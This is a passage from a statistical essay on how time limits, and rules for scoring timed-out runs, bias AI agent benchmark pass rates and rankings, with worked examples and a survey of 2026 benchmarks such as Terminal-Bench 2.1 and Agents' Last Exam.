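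For an agent evaluation, this would mean shuffling the tasks, choosing checkpoints in advance (for example, after 50, 100 and 200 runs), and calculating each score once all the runs up to that checkpoint have finished. Until the next checkpoint, the evaluator must ignore any later runs that have already finished. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method therefore does not always use all the available results.

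The evaluator has to choose beforehand how many runs to score. Otherwise that number depends on how quickly the runs finish, even if they are scored in list order. For example, an evaluator might stop after half an hour and score only the runs listed before the first unfinished one. If all the runs started together, the scored runs end just before the first hard task and include only easy ones, so their expected pass rate is 90%.

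### A fixed list of tasks

The examples so far assume an endless supply of random tasks. A real benchmark has a fixed list, and a batch runs each task once or a set number of times. The runs are therefore not independent, because an easy task that has been used up cannot come up again. If the order is random, they are still exchangeable, which is all the proof of the identity requires.

Survey statisticians worked on this version of the problem first. Pathak (1976), in *Unbiased Estimation in Fixed Cost Sequential Sampling Schemes*, considered surveys that examine units, such as farms or households, one after another until the total cost reaches a set amount. Each unit's cost depends on something like its size or distance and isn't known in advance. As Gamrot (2018) describes the procedure in *Surveying populations when individual sampling costs are not homogenous*, the surveyor draws units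 at random without replacement, leaves out the one that would exceed the budget, and takes the plain mean of the rest. That mean is unbiased as long as the budget covers the most expensive unit, even though cheap units are sampled more often than expensive ones.

An example with four easy tasks, one hard task and a single worker with 60 minutes shows how both can be true. The hard task finishes only if it comes first, which has a probability of 20%. Each easy task finishes if it comes before the hard one, which has a probability of 50%. The hard task therefore appears in the results less often than any easy task, but it counts for more when it does, because it is then the only result and makes up the whole average. The expected score is again 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80%.

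This balance depends on stopping at the first task that does not fit. Gamrot also studies a "greedy" rule, which skips such a task and looks for a shorter one to use up the remaining budget. A scheduler that fills the last minutes of a batch with short tasks would do much the same. Suppose three tasks take one, two and three hours, and the budget is four hours. The greedy rule always samples the one-hour task and one of the others, so the one-hour task gets half the weight in the expected average instead of a third.

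Gamrot credits Fattorini with a correction that weights each result by the inverse of its chance of being in the sample, and estimates that chance by simulating the selection many times. The simulation requires knowing in advance how long every run will take. Evaluators rarely know this, so it is simpler not to attempt the correction.

A fixed order breaks the result altogether. Take the invented benchmark as a list of 100 tasks, with one worker and nine hours:

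| Order of tasks | Finished runs | Expected pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy first | 80 easy, 2 hard | 88.8% |
| Hard first | 9 hard | 40% |
| Random | varies | 80% |

The first two figures describe the same agent on the same benchmark. A less obvious ordering, such as sorting the list by software project, can have a similar effect if the projects differ in difficulty. Shuffling is easy, but the evaluator has to do it before the batch starts.

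With several workers, the evaluator can shuffle the tasks and split them into one list per worker, each long enough to last until the deadline. The identity then applies to each list. If the workers run out of tasks before the deadline, only the slow runs are still going. In the extreme case of 100 workers and 100 tasks, each worker has a single run, so stopping the batch after 30 minutes has the same effect as a 30-minute limit on every run.

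## What changes when every run has its own time limit?

The identity from the previous section also holds when each run has its own time limit c, which replaces the batch budget t. The right-hand side, E[X; τ ≤ c], then equals the timed pass rate. The untimed pass rate also includes E[X; τ > c], the contribution from runs that would pass but take longer than c.

### Why more runs do not help

In a long batch, this missing part is negligible because almost no run outlasts the whole time budget. A limit on a single run is often much closer to the length of a typical run. *ClawBench* (2026), a test of everyday online tasks, allows 30 minutes per run, and the median run of the model GLM-5 took 29 minutes. In the invented benchmark, a 30-minute limit lowers the pass rate by 8 percentage points.

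An evaluator with a batch budget can reduce the loss by extending the budget. When each run has its own limit, adding tasks or repeats reduces the random error but not the bias, much as adding workers does under a batch budget. If the evaluator draws tasks at random, 100 runs of the invented benchmark give a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 81%, which still includes the untimed rate of 80%. With 1,000 runs, the interval is 69% to 75%, which excludes it. Repeating the same tasks doesn't remove the bias either, because a task that always takes an hour times out on every attempt.

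Changing the averaging formula can't solve this problem. Glynn and Heidelberger prove this by comparing two simulations that differ only in the results of runs longer than the limit. Both produce the same records up to the limit, so any formula applied to those records gives the same estimate for both. The true averages differ, so the estimate must be wrong for at least one of them. With pass/fail results, the second simulation would swap passes and failures among the long runs. In the invented benchmark, 12 of the 20 hard runs would then pass instead of 8, and the untimed rate would be 84% instead of 80%, with no change in the records. Without further assumptions about the long runs, an evaluator can estimate the untimed rate only by letting at least some runs continue past the limit.

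Discarding runs still in progress at the cutoff also stops working as a correction. In a nine-hour batch, this removes about one in 35 of each worker's runs. With a limit on each run, it removes every run longer than the limit c, so the average of the remaining runs is the finished-only pass rate.

The table compares three ways to treat a worker that has finished nothing by the deadline. When each run has its own time limit, every run counts as a separate worker.

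| Treatment of a worker with no finished run | Nine-hour batch, per-worker average | 30-minute limit on each run |
|---|---|---|
| Score it as zero | 80% | 72% |
| Leave it out | 80% | 90% |
| Let it complete its first run | 80% | 80% |

The choice makes no difference in the nine-hour batch, because every worker finishes at least one run, but under the 30-minute limit it determines which of the three pass rates the evaluator gets.

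### Where the comparison with length bias ends

A time limit on each run stops any run that would take longer than the limit. If τ is the run time on a given task and c is the limit, the chance of stopping a run is P(τ > c), which the mean run time doesn't determine. This mechanism differs from length bias, which arises under a batch deadline because the deadline interrupts a run with probability proportional to its length.

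Suppose every run on one task takes 28 minutes. On another task, four runs in five take 10 minutes and the fifth takes an hour, for a mean of 20 minutes. A batch deadline is more likely to interrupt a run on the first task, because that task takes up more of the machine's time. A 30-minute limit on each run never cuts off the first task's runs, but it cuts off one in five of the second's.

If the hard runs in the invented benchmark took two hours instead of one, the chance that a batch deadline interrupts a hard run would rise from 75% to 86%. With a 30-minute limit on each run, the results would stay the same because every hard run already times out.

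Timeouts scored as failures stay in the denominator of a timed pass rate, so hard tasks still make up 20% of the runs being averaged. The limit changes the recorded results of those runs but not their weight in the average.

The weights change only if the evaluator drops timed-out runs, which shifts weight towards tasks with shorter runs. Each task's weight becomes proportional to P(τ ≤ c), the chance that a run on it finishes in time. In the invented benchmark, the weight of the hard tasks falls from 20% to zero.

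Technical failures do produce something close to true length bias. If they occur at random, a run's exposure to them is proportional to its length. Suppose failures occur once per ten hours of running time on average. They then interrupt about 0.8% of the 5-minute runs and 9.5% of the 60-minute runs. About 74% of the interrupted runs are hard, close to the 75% that the length-biased distribution gives.

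Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, dealt with this problem on the benchmark of small games described earlier. His agent played each of 25 public games once, and difficult games could take about 48 hours. If the agent software crashed or froze, his program restarted it up to ten times without resetting the game. A long outage at the model provider or an exhausted subscription could still end a playthrough. Rodionov reported these playthroughs as interrupted and did not rerun them. He reasoned that an agent struggling with a game usually takes longer and scores lower, so its playthrough is more likely to be interrupted. Rerunning interrupted playthroughs would therefore discard low-scoring ones more often than high-scoring ones.

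### The error of each scoring rule

The size of the error depends on three quantities:

- q = P(τ > c), the timeout rate.
- s, the pass rate of runs that finish within the limit.
- l, the pass rate that the longer runs would have had without a limit.

The untimed pass rate is (1 − q)·s + q·l. In the invented benchmark with a 30-minute limit, q is 20%, s is 90% and l is 40%, which gives 72% + 8% = 80%.

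**Counting timeouts as failures** gives an estimated pass rate of (1 − q)·s. The error is −q·l, which equals −P(X = 1, τ > c), or −8 points in the example. It is never positive, and it is zero only if no long run would have passed.

**Dropping timeouts** gives s, the pass rate of short runs. The error is q·(s − l), the timeout rate times the difference in pass rate between short and long runs. In the example, this is 0.2 × (90% − 40%) = +10 points. The error is negative if long runs would have passed more often than short ones, which might happen with an agent that gives up quickly on tasks it can't do.

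Neither rule is always closer to the untimed rate. Dropping timeouts is more accurate when l is more than half of s, that is, when long runs would pass more than half as often as short ones. In the example, 40% is just under half of 90%, so counting timeouts as failures is slightly better. The evaluator can't check this condition from the time-limited runs, because the limit stops long runs before their outcomes are known.

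**Grading the unfinished work** gives a third quantity. If g is the share of timed-out runs whose unfinished work passes, the score is (1 − q)·s + q·g and the error is q·(g − l). If g is 11.8%, the share Buchanan and colleagues found on Terminal-Bench, the example score is 5.6 points too low. The score would be too high if agents often had a passing answer at the time limit and would have spoiled it by continuing.

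The same arithmetic works for partial scores. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun and colleagues stop each run after five hours and grade whatever is in the output folder. The 3.8% of runs that reached this limit scored 20.7 out of 100 on average, compared with 33.2 for the others. The overall mean is therefore about 32.7. It would be 31.9 if timeouts scored zero and 33.2 if the evaluators dropped them. Because so few runs timed out, the choice of rule changes the mean by only about 1.3 points.

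A small experiment shows how an evaluator can check whether the rule matters. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) compares ways of condensing a coding agent's history when it gets too long. Nine runs reached a 90-minute limit. Under the rule fixed in advance, the experimenters graded what the agent had committed, meaning saved to the project's version history. They then rescored the runs in two other ways:

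| Treatment of the nine runs | First method | Second method | Third method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade what the agent had committed | 24 | 12 | 13 |
| Count as unsuccessful | 22 | 12 | 13 |
| Count as successful if the run looked on track | 25 | 14 | 15 |

The numbers are counts of successful runs. The rule fixed in advance happened to favour the first method, because two of its timed-out runs had already committed a successful solution and the other methods' timed-out runs had committed nothing. All the paper's statistical tests remained significant under all three treatments. The last row is a guess at the untimed result, because someone had to judge afterwards which runs would have succeeded.

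### Starting again or continuing

Some evaluators give a timed-out run another chance. Restarting it from scratch and letting it continue may sound similar, but they estimate different things.

To see the difference, the run times on a single task have to vary. Suppose half the runs on a hard task now take 20 minutes and pass 60% of the time, while the other half take an hour and pass 20% of the time. Hard tasks still have an overall pass rate of 40%, and the untimed rate is still 80%. With a 30-minute limit, the expected scores are:

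| Treatment of timeouts | Expected score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 78% | −2 points |
| Drop, and pool the remaining runs | 86.7% | +6.7 points |
| Restart until a run finishes | 84% | +4 points |
| Continue for another 30 minutes | 80% | none |

With restarts, hard tasks still count for 20%, but each one's result now comes from a 20-minute run, which passes 60% of the time. The error is the timeout rate times the difference in pass rate between short and long runs *on the same task*, averaged over tasks. If an agent takes longer and fails more often when it struggles on a task, as Rodionov expects, restarting raises the score.

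Continuing a run extends its time limit without selecting anything, so the score is a timed pass rate with a larger c. In this example, an extra half hour is enough for every run to finish.

### How a limit can reverse a ranking

A time limit can change agents' rankings because it can lower some scores more than others. The loss in an agent's score, P(X = 1, τ > c), depends on how fast the agent is and on what it would have achieved with more time. On *ClawBench*, the same 30-minute limit ended 48.4% of GLM-5's runs without a pass, but only 2.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

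Let a second agent take the original invented benchmark. It also needs 5 minutes for an easy task, but passes 85% of them instead of 90%. On hard tasks it needs 25 minutes instead of 60, and passes 30% instead of 40%. It is less likely to pass either kind of task, and its untimed pass rate is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 30% = 74%, compared with 80% for the first agent. Their timed pass rates depend on the limit:

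| Time limit | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes to just under 25 | 72% | 68% |
| 25 minutes to just under 60 | 72% | 74% |
| 60 minutes or more | 80% | 74% |

Under a 30-minute limit, the second agent ranks higher. The first agent leads by 6 points without a limit, but the limit lowers its pass rate by 8 points and leaves the second agent's unchanged. In general, the order reverses when the leader's drop exceeds the other agent's by more than the untimed lead.

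As the limit grows, the order changes twice. The first agent leads at 20 minutes, falls behind at 30 and leads again at 60. An evaluator who tried only 20 and 60 minutes would find the same agent ahead both times and might conclude that the ranking doesn't depend on the limit.

More runs make the reversed ranking look more convincing. With 100 runs per agent on randomly drawn tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the second agent's 2-point lead could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 runs per agent, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points, and the same lead is more than three standard errors.

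Under the other scoring rules, the first agent is ahead at 30 minutes, but not by the correct 6 points. Dropping timeouts gives pass rates of 90% and 74%, a lead of 16 points. Grading the unfinished work, with 11.8% of timeouts passing, gives 74.4% and 74%, a lead of 0.4 points.

Excluding timed-out runs can also raise an agent's score for being slower on hard tasks. If the second agent needed 35 minutes for them instead of 25, its finished-only rate at a 30-minute limit would rise from 74% to 85%, because the average would no longer include the hard tasks, which it usually fails. Its timed rate would fall from 74% to 68%.

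### Which rules benchmarks use

Each of these rules appears in at least one evaluation published in 2026, and some evaluations combine several. Their rules often cover more than timeouts, because they may treat missing output and technical failures differently.

The strictest protocols score every timeout as zero. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether personal assistants improve by using what they retained from earlier sessions. An episode that times out or crashes scores zero, and the researchers don't rerun it. The limit is 300 seconds for most agents but 1,200 seconds for Agent-Zero, which splits its work among sub-agents and therefore makes more model calls. At 300 seconds, a noticeable share of Agent-Zero's runs ended before it had completed a single task. The scores are therefore timed rates for two different limits, and Xue and colleagues say they don't intend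 the comparison as a head-to-head contest.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, allows 1,200 seconds per task. It counts a timeout as a failure if a person has verified that the agent was not converging on a solution, and it excludes infrastructure failures from the denominator. The human check helps distinguish an agent that was making no progress from one that was waiting for a slow server, since both can run out of time.

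*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) studies teams of agents, partly on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Unfinished tasks score zero, and all 89 tasks stay in the denominator. For finished tasks, the grader scores the state in which the agents leave the environment.

Timeouts don't always lower a benchmark's headline score. The success rate in *TML-Bench* counts only runs that succeed within the time limit, but the main leaderboard uses the median score of each model's earliest five *successful* runs at each combination of competition and time limit. That median excludes runs that time out. The leaderboard includes only the ten models with five successes in all twelve combinations, so a model that times out too often would be left out of the ranking.

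Graders that accept unfinished work need a rule for runs that leave nothing to grade. In *CLOSER-Bench*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) test agents on hardware design. They keep a timed-out run if it leaves a patch that can be scored, and report that it timed out. They report a score only when the grader produces a result. Read literally, this means a timed-out run with no usable patch is left out of the average, while one with a poor patch is included. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can control how long they work, uses the graders of existing benchmarks. It avoids this problem by giving zero to the 56 runs that left nothing to grade, whether the agent had saved no work or the work was lost when the run ended.

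Two benchmarks restart timed-out attempts from scratch. One is *EverydayBench*, by Huang and colleagues. If an attempt there ends normally but the required output is missing or unreadable, they score it zero and don't rerun it.

In *sudo L7*, Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026) give agents three attempts of up to five hours at each of 60 software-engineering tasks. They discard and rerun any attempt that reaches the limit, even if the grader has already scored it. If no rerun produces a valid grade, they leave the attempt out of the pass rate. One published score, 14.1% for a model called Inkling 2 Small, doesn't correspond to a whole number of passes out of 180 attempts. Heiner and colleagues conclude that it comes from fewer attempts than the other scores. The leaderboard doesn't list the number of attempts, so readers can't tell how many are missing or whether timeouts were the cause.

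*When History Is Multimodal* (2026), a paper on how agents manage long histories, instead lets an agent that runs out of time or steps without an answer resume with its existing history, up to five times. According to the paper, discarding these runs would "optimistically bias accuracy toward easier, timeout-free portions of each benchmark". This is the error q·(s − l) in the usual case where short runs pass more often than long ones. If each continuation gets a full new allowance, the score is a timed rate with a limit up to six times the stated one.

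Rules for handling technical failures can favour short runs even where timeouts count as failures. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents make existing programs run faster, scores timeouts along with the agent's other failures. For the eight agents with three scored runs per task, the evaluators scored 768 runs and left another 341 unscored because of failed model calls, cancellations or runtime errors in the infrastructure. They filled each gap by continuing the interrupted run or starting a new one. A run's score never affects whether it counts, but its length still could. Continuing an interrupted run doesn't favour short runs, but replacing it with a new one does if long runs have more failed calls. Rodionov avoided this kind of selection.

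Two evaluations with the same tasks and scoring rule may still have different time limits. *A²E* (2026), which uses Terminal-Bench 2.1, reports that the benchmark's official limits vary by task from 600 to 12,000 seconds. *Mid-Harness* (2026) triples these limits because models on its own servers generate text more slowly than commercial services do. This compensates for the slower generation, but it also gives the agent three times as long for commands that run at normal speed. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) allows five hours for every run, 30 times the shortest official limit and 1.5 times the longest. It compares its scores with a baseline that had the same five hours and with the official leaderboard, where the shorter limits apply.

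## Which runs time out, and would they have passed?

A time limit lowers a score substantially only if it stops many runs and a fair number of them would have passed with more time. Both are assumed in the invented benchmark, along with the premise that harder tasks take longer. Data from real agents partly support that premise, though the difference in time is often small. It is harder to establish whether stopped runs would have passed, because few evaluators let them continue.

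### Do harder tasks take longer?

The largest dataset comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents. They measured a task's difficulty by how many agents solved it, and a run's length by its number of steps. All 19 agents took more steps on harder tasks, but the rank correlations were weak to moderate, between 0.13 and 0.57 in size. The 55 tasks that no agent solved make up 11% of the benchmark and used 12.4% of the computing effort, so a run on one of them took about 13% more effort than the average run. In the invented benchmark, by contrast, a hard run takes twelve times as long as an easy one.

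Each agent's failed runs were also longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports the same pattern for three agents on two versions of SWE-bench, where failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average and varied more in length. Caps on the number of steps may explain part of this gap, because a run that reaches the cap is long and usually fails.

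Across tasks, an agent's longer runs are more likely to fail, but the pattern reverses slightly when different agents attempt the same task. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the successful agents averaged 44.0 steps and the unsuccessful ones 39.6. A likely reason is that stronger agents read more code before editing and test more.

How much restarting timed-out runs distorts a score depends on whether an agent's slow runs on a given task pass less often than its fast ones. Neither comparison shows this, because Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent and task. Three of the agents were also missing between 1 and 57 runs each because of timeouts or infrastructure failures, so the data lack some of the most relevant runs.

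Steps are only a rough guide to time, since one step can take a second or an hour. In *AgenticDataBench* (2026), a benchmark of 344 data-analysis tasks, marketing tasks had the largest share of failures from time and step limits, mainly because agents kept reloading files of about a gigabyte. The size of the data slowed those runs, so their slowness is little indication of how hard the analysis was.

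### Timeouts in Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* measures time directly, with a five-hour limit. Sun and colleagues break down its timeouts by three tiers of tasks. Near-Term tasks are those current agents can partly complete, Full-Spectrum tasks cover all 55 of the benchmark's professional fields, and Last-Exam tasks are the hardest. The table's last column, calculated from the others, shows how much the mean score would have risen if every timed-out run had earned full marks.

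| Tier | Timeout rate | Mean score of timed-out runs | Mean score of other runs | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 3.1% | 39.2 | 48.6 | 1.9 points |
| Full-Spectrum | 3.2% | 17.7 | 25.9 | 2.6 points |
| Last-Exam | 6.4% | 1.3 | 7.0 | 6.3 points |
| All runs | 3.8% | 20.7 | 33.2 | 3.0 points |

Runs in the hardest tier, Last-Exam, timed out about twice as often as runs in the other two tiers. Near-Term and Full-Spectrum had almost the same timeout rate, even though agents score far lower on Full-Spectrum tasks. Almost 94% of Last-Exam runs ended on their own, with an average score of 7 out of 100, and many of the failed runs ended with hours left. In ALE-Claw, the benchmark's own harness, GPT-5.5 averaged about 28 minutes per Last-Exam task, 18 per Near-Term task and 15 per Full-Spectrum task.

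Timed-out runs scored 12.5 points lower than the others overall, partly because a larger share of them were on the hardest tasks. A mix of 48% Near-Term, 32% Full-Spectrum and 20% Last-Exam runs closely reproduces the overall figures and puts about a third of the timeouts in the Last-Exam tier. If each timed-out run had scored the average of the other runs in its tier, these runs would have averaged 28.4. The mix of tiers therefore explains about 5 of the 12.5 points, and lower scores within tiers explain about 8.

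The gap within tiers does not measure how much the time limit lowered scores. The stopped runs may have been on the harder tasks in each tier, or the agents may have been struggling and would have scored poorly anyway. Some agents may have had good work in progress that they had not yet saved to the output folder.

Whatever the timed-out runs would have scored, the five-hour limit lowered the benchmark's overall mean by at most 3 points. If they had all earned full marks, 3.8% of runs would have gained 79.3 points each, raising the mean from 32.7 to 35.7. If they had only matched the other runs in their tiers, the mean would have risen by about 0.3 points. The limit could have mattered more in the Last-Exam tier, where full marks for the timed-out runs would almost double the mean of 6.6.

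The harness also affects which runs time out. When four harnesses ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same 105 Linux tasks, the timeout rate was 0.3% with OpenHands, 0.4% with Hermes, 2.0% with ForgeCode and 4.4% with Terminus. The lowest rates probably come from only one or two timed-out runs, but the difference between OpenHands and Terminus is larger than the difference between the easiest and hardest tiers. Timed-out runs scored zero with all four harnesses, but with the Codex harness they averaged 35.1, almost as much as the 36.8 of its other runs.

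### Slow by chance or slow on hard problems?

A run may time out because the problem is hard for the model, or because of bad luck, such as a busy server or an unproductive line of reasoning. Running it again helps to tell the two apart, since a run that was only unlucky should often finish in time on the second try.

Chatterjee (2026), in *DARMOK*, did this with single model calls. Darmok is a program that solves British cryptic crosswords by sending each clue to several models. It gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 90 seconds per clue. Chatterjee took 200 calls that had timed out and ran them again with a limit of 180 seconds:

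| Result of the second call | Calls |
|---|---|
| Finished in under 90 seconds | 48 |
| Finished in 90 to 180 seconds | 50 |
| Did not finish in 180 seconds | 102 |

About a quarter of the calls would have met the original limit on the second attempt. Chatterjee attributes this to varying waits in the provider's queue. A new call also starts its reasoning over, so some may have found a shorter route to an answer. The other three quarters were slow both times, which suggests that something about the clue made them slow.

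Slow answers were also much less accurate. Of the 55 calls that finished in 90 to 180 seconds, including five earlier calls that had slightly overrun the limit, 21 (38.2%) were correct. Normally, 98.6% of calls that finished within 90 seconds were correct. The slow calls were probably on harder clues, so the difference doesn't prove that long reasoning causes errors. The model's stated confidence didn't reflect the lower accuracy, with a median of 99 out of 100 for the slow answers.

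These figures allow a rough estimate of how many timed-out calls could have succeeded. If the 48 fast calls were as accurate as normal ones, and the 50 slow calls were right 38.2% of the time, about 66 of the 200 second calls would have been correct, or one in three. That is far below the usual accuracy but far above the zero assumed when timeouts are scored as failures.

How much extra time helped depended on the model. Claude Fable 5 was right in 11 of the 12 calls (91.7%) that took between 90 and 150 seconds. Chatterjee therefore gave Claude a limit of 150 seconds and left Gemini's at 90.

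A rerun can mislead if the cause of the delay persists. During the final of the *Times* Crossword Championship in October 2026, Google's servers slowed down and Gemini timed out on 23 of 30 clues, compared with 1 to 8 in each of the six earlier puzzles. Seven calls finished within the limit, and six of them took 64 to 89 seconds to produce an amount of text that normally takes 12 to 24. The program retried the 23 clues at once, and 16 timed out again. Someone who saw only the results of the two attempts might have concluded that the clues were hard.

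These were all single calls, but an agent's run may contain dozens. Delays partly cancel out over many calls if they are independent, but not if a slowdown lasts for the whole run. One slow response therefore matters less to an agent with an hour than to a crossword program with 90 seconds. An agent can also use extra time to test its work and correct mistakes, which a model answering a crossword clue in one call cannot do in the same way. For these reasons, the 38.2% accuracy of slow calls is a poor guide to the pass rate of slow agent runs.

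### A large and a small model

The same kind of time limit can end a much larger share of a strong model's runs than of a weak model's. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran agents based on two versions of Google's Gemma 4 on bug-fixing tasks. The time limit ended 12.6% of the larger model's (31B) runs and 0.3% of the smaller model's (E4B).

| | Large model | Small model |
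|---|---|---|
| Runs ended by the time limit | 12.6% | 0.3% |
| Average time when solved | 231 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Average time when not solved | 341 seconds | 84 seconds |

The small model mostly failed by submitting a wrong fix after about a minute and a half. In 97% of its 3,212 unsolved runs, the agent declared its work finished. Nguyen concludes that more time "would change almost nothing" for this model. The two columns cover different tasks and machines, but the models had 26 tasks in common. On those tasks, the large model solved 38.5% of its runs and took 226 seconds on average, while the small one solved 12.8% and took 64 seconds.

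On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, Buchanan and colleagues found that timeouts dominated the results of the weakest agents. A weak agent can give up early with a wrong answer or keep trying until time runs out, so its timeout rate is a poor measure of its ability.

Nguyen's experiments also weakly suggest that some of the large model's stopped runs would have passed. Three versions of one agent attempted the same 30 tasks. The original solved 20 and timed out on 3. A version with a shorter time limit and more tool calls solved 17 and timed out on 7. A third, with a shorter limit and a rewritten prompt, solved 15 and timed out on 11. Successes fell as timeouts rose, as they would if the shorter limits had cut off runs that were going to pass. But a difference of five tasks in 30 could easily be due to chance. The versions also differed in other ways and ran in separate sessions.

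### Runs that go in circles

More time helps little when an agent keeps repeating itself. *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests judgments about scientific ideas, limits the number of messages in a run. Its runs most often went unfinished because agents got stuck in loops and used up their messages on repeated searches and debugging.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts a run as repetitive if the agent makes the same tool call at least three times in a row. One model did so in 12.4% of its runs. In the paper's example, an agent entered the command "HEAD NORTH" three times. That could also be a sensible way to cross a map, so the rule may catch some runs that were making progress. Another model tended to restate a plan that had already failed. In one run, it was still saying at turn 71 that it was giving up.

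In *AgenticDataBench*, less than 0.6% of tasks exceeded the overall limits on time or steps. The paper reports rerunning a sample of up to ten of these with higher limits and finding no significant improvement, because the agents mostly continued their unproductive loops. This evidence is more relevant than the crossword calls because it covers whole agent runs, but the sample is very small. Even if all ten reruns had failed, the true pass rate of such runs could be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

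Loops can also make easy tasks time out. In one *CRM-Agent-Bench* run, a customer asked for the status of an order. The agent asked for a PIN it didn't need, and the model playing the customer invented one. The agent submitted this PIN 18 times, and the system rejected it each time. During the loop, the agent also looked up the order and found that its status was "Delivered", but it still hadn't told the customer when the 600-second limit ended the run. It had the information it needed to reply correctly, but with ten more minutes it might only have kept submitting rejected PINs.

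However, a run that appears to be stuck in a loop is not always lost. In a separate experiment, Chatterjee gave Gemini 4 Argon whole crosswords of 30 clues, with a cap of 32,768 tokens per attempt. Six of 21 attempts reached the cap before the model had written any answers. In its reasoning for those six, the model kept returning to one or two difficult clues. All six were attempts at the same three puzzles, which the model tried nine times in total.

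Chatterjee then doubled the cap and ran nine new attempts at those puzzles. All nine finished, with 268 of 270 clues correct and seven perfect grids, compared with three under the original cap. The new attempts started from scratch, so they don't show how each stopped attempt would have ended. But if the original attempts had been stuck in endless loops, some of the new ones should have got stuck too.

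## How far do time limits move published scores and rankings?

An evaluator can measure how much a time limit lowers scores by raising the limit and running the agents again. Buchanan and colleagues did this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and for one model the longer limits removed most of a 30-point difference between two harnesses. Other evaluators could have shortened their limits without changing the ranking. The effect depends on how many runs that would have passed are cut off by the limit, and on whether it cuts off more of them for one agent than another.

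### Raising the limits on Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks. Buchanan and colleagues made it by correcting 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. They tested 19 agents, each a model in one of four harnesses. The harnesses were Terminus-2, which is the benchmark's own baseline, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

Under the standard limits, more than half of all failed runs were timeouts. The share was 68% with Claude Code and 18% with Gemini CLI, but the two ran different models, so the gap doesn't show that Claude Code is the slower harness. Timeouts can also make up most of an agent's failures even if few of its runs time out, as long as it rarely submits a wrong answer.

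Some timed-out runs pass, because the benchmark grades unfinished work. Suppose an agent fails 40 runs out of 100, and 20 of those failures are timeouts. If 11.8% of its timed-out runs pass, which is the average mentioned earlier, then about 23 runs timed out, and about three of the agent's 60 passes came from those runs.

These figures exclude the roughly 27% of raw trials that ended in infrastructure errors, such as sandbox crashes, interruptions at the model provider and failed logins. This avoids counting those errors as agent failures, but it may also undercount timeouts. Longer runs are more likely to hit a random fault, so some of the excluded runs would probably have reached the time limit.

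Buchanan and colleagues multiplied the time limits by up to 32 for some of the agents to see how the limits affected scores. The official limits range from 10 to 200 minutes, so the longest extended limits ranged from 5 hours 20 minutes to more than four days. Agents could stop once they finished.

The clearest result comes from two OpenAI models that ran in both Codex and Terminus-2 with the same reasoning setting. Under the standard limits, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, and GPT 5.4 mini about 30 points higher. With limits 32 times as long, the gap for GPT 5.4 mini shrank to 5 points. The paper's abstract says the gap for GPT 5.4 closed, while its main text says most of it did. Codex's advantage under the standard limits therefore came mainly from speed.

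With more time, Codex's lead over Terminus-2 for GPT 5.4 mini shrank by 25 points. Unless the model did worse in Codex, its score in Terminus-2 rose by at least 25 points. Extra time only helps runs that the standard limits would have stopped, so those limits had kept at least a quarter of all the model's Terminus-2 runs from passing, give or take a few points for chance. In *Agents' Last Exam*, by comparison, the five-hour limit lowered the overall mean by at most 3 points.

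At the longest limits, few runs timed out except those of the small Qwen 3.5 models, and most of the remaining failures were on tasks that the agents could not solve even with time to spare. Buchanan and colleagues plotted coverage, the chance that at least one of several runs solves a task, against the time allowed. Gemma 4 31B and two Qwen models solved many more tasks as the limits grew, but their coverage levelled off below that of the stronger models. For these models, the standard limits had cut off some runs that would have passed with more time and others that would have failed anyway.

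The ranking of the strongest agents may also depend on the time allowed. GLM 5.1 reached high coverage with much smaller budgets than the other agents. GPT 5.4 eventually reached high coverage too, but used more tokens. GPT 5.4 finished ahead on the unrepaired version of the benchmark, but GLM 5.1 overtook it on the repaired version by solving eight more tasks. This comparison reflects the harnesses as well as the models, because GLM 5.1 ran in Claude Code and GPT 5.4 ran in Terminus-2, which had slowed it down.

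The repairs to the tasks had a smaller effect than the time limits had on GPT 5.4 mini. They changed individual agents' scores by up to 12 points and moved agents by at most three places in the rankings. As part of the repairs, Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limit on four tasks. The task writers had based the limits on their own use of time and memory, and some were so tight that the known correct solution barely fitted. On one of the four tasks, which involves cracking a password-protected archive, Buchanan and colleagues changed only the time and memory, and the average pass rate rose from 75% to 86.7%.

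### Lowering the limits on recorded runs

In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran agents under a generous time limit, recorded how long each attempt took, and calculated what the scores would have been under shorter limits.

The tasks were questions in subjects such as mathematics and science, with final answers that a program can check. Three models (Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6) answered them in three harnesses (OpenClaw, OpenCode and ZeroClaw). Each model also answered in a single response without tools. The time limit was 155 minutes, though OpenClaw had its own slightly lower limit.

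The table gives the time per attempt, averaged over nine model-benchmark pairs. Each row covers 6,848 attempts, including failures and timeouts.

| System | Mean | Median | Time within which 90% finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 11.4 min | 7.2 min | 18.7 min |
| OpenClaw | 9.6 min | 4.4 min | 27.3 min |
| OpenCode | 8.8 min | 3.6 min | 24.2 min |
| ZeroClaw | 8.6 min | 4.3 min | 19.8 min |

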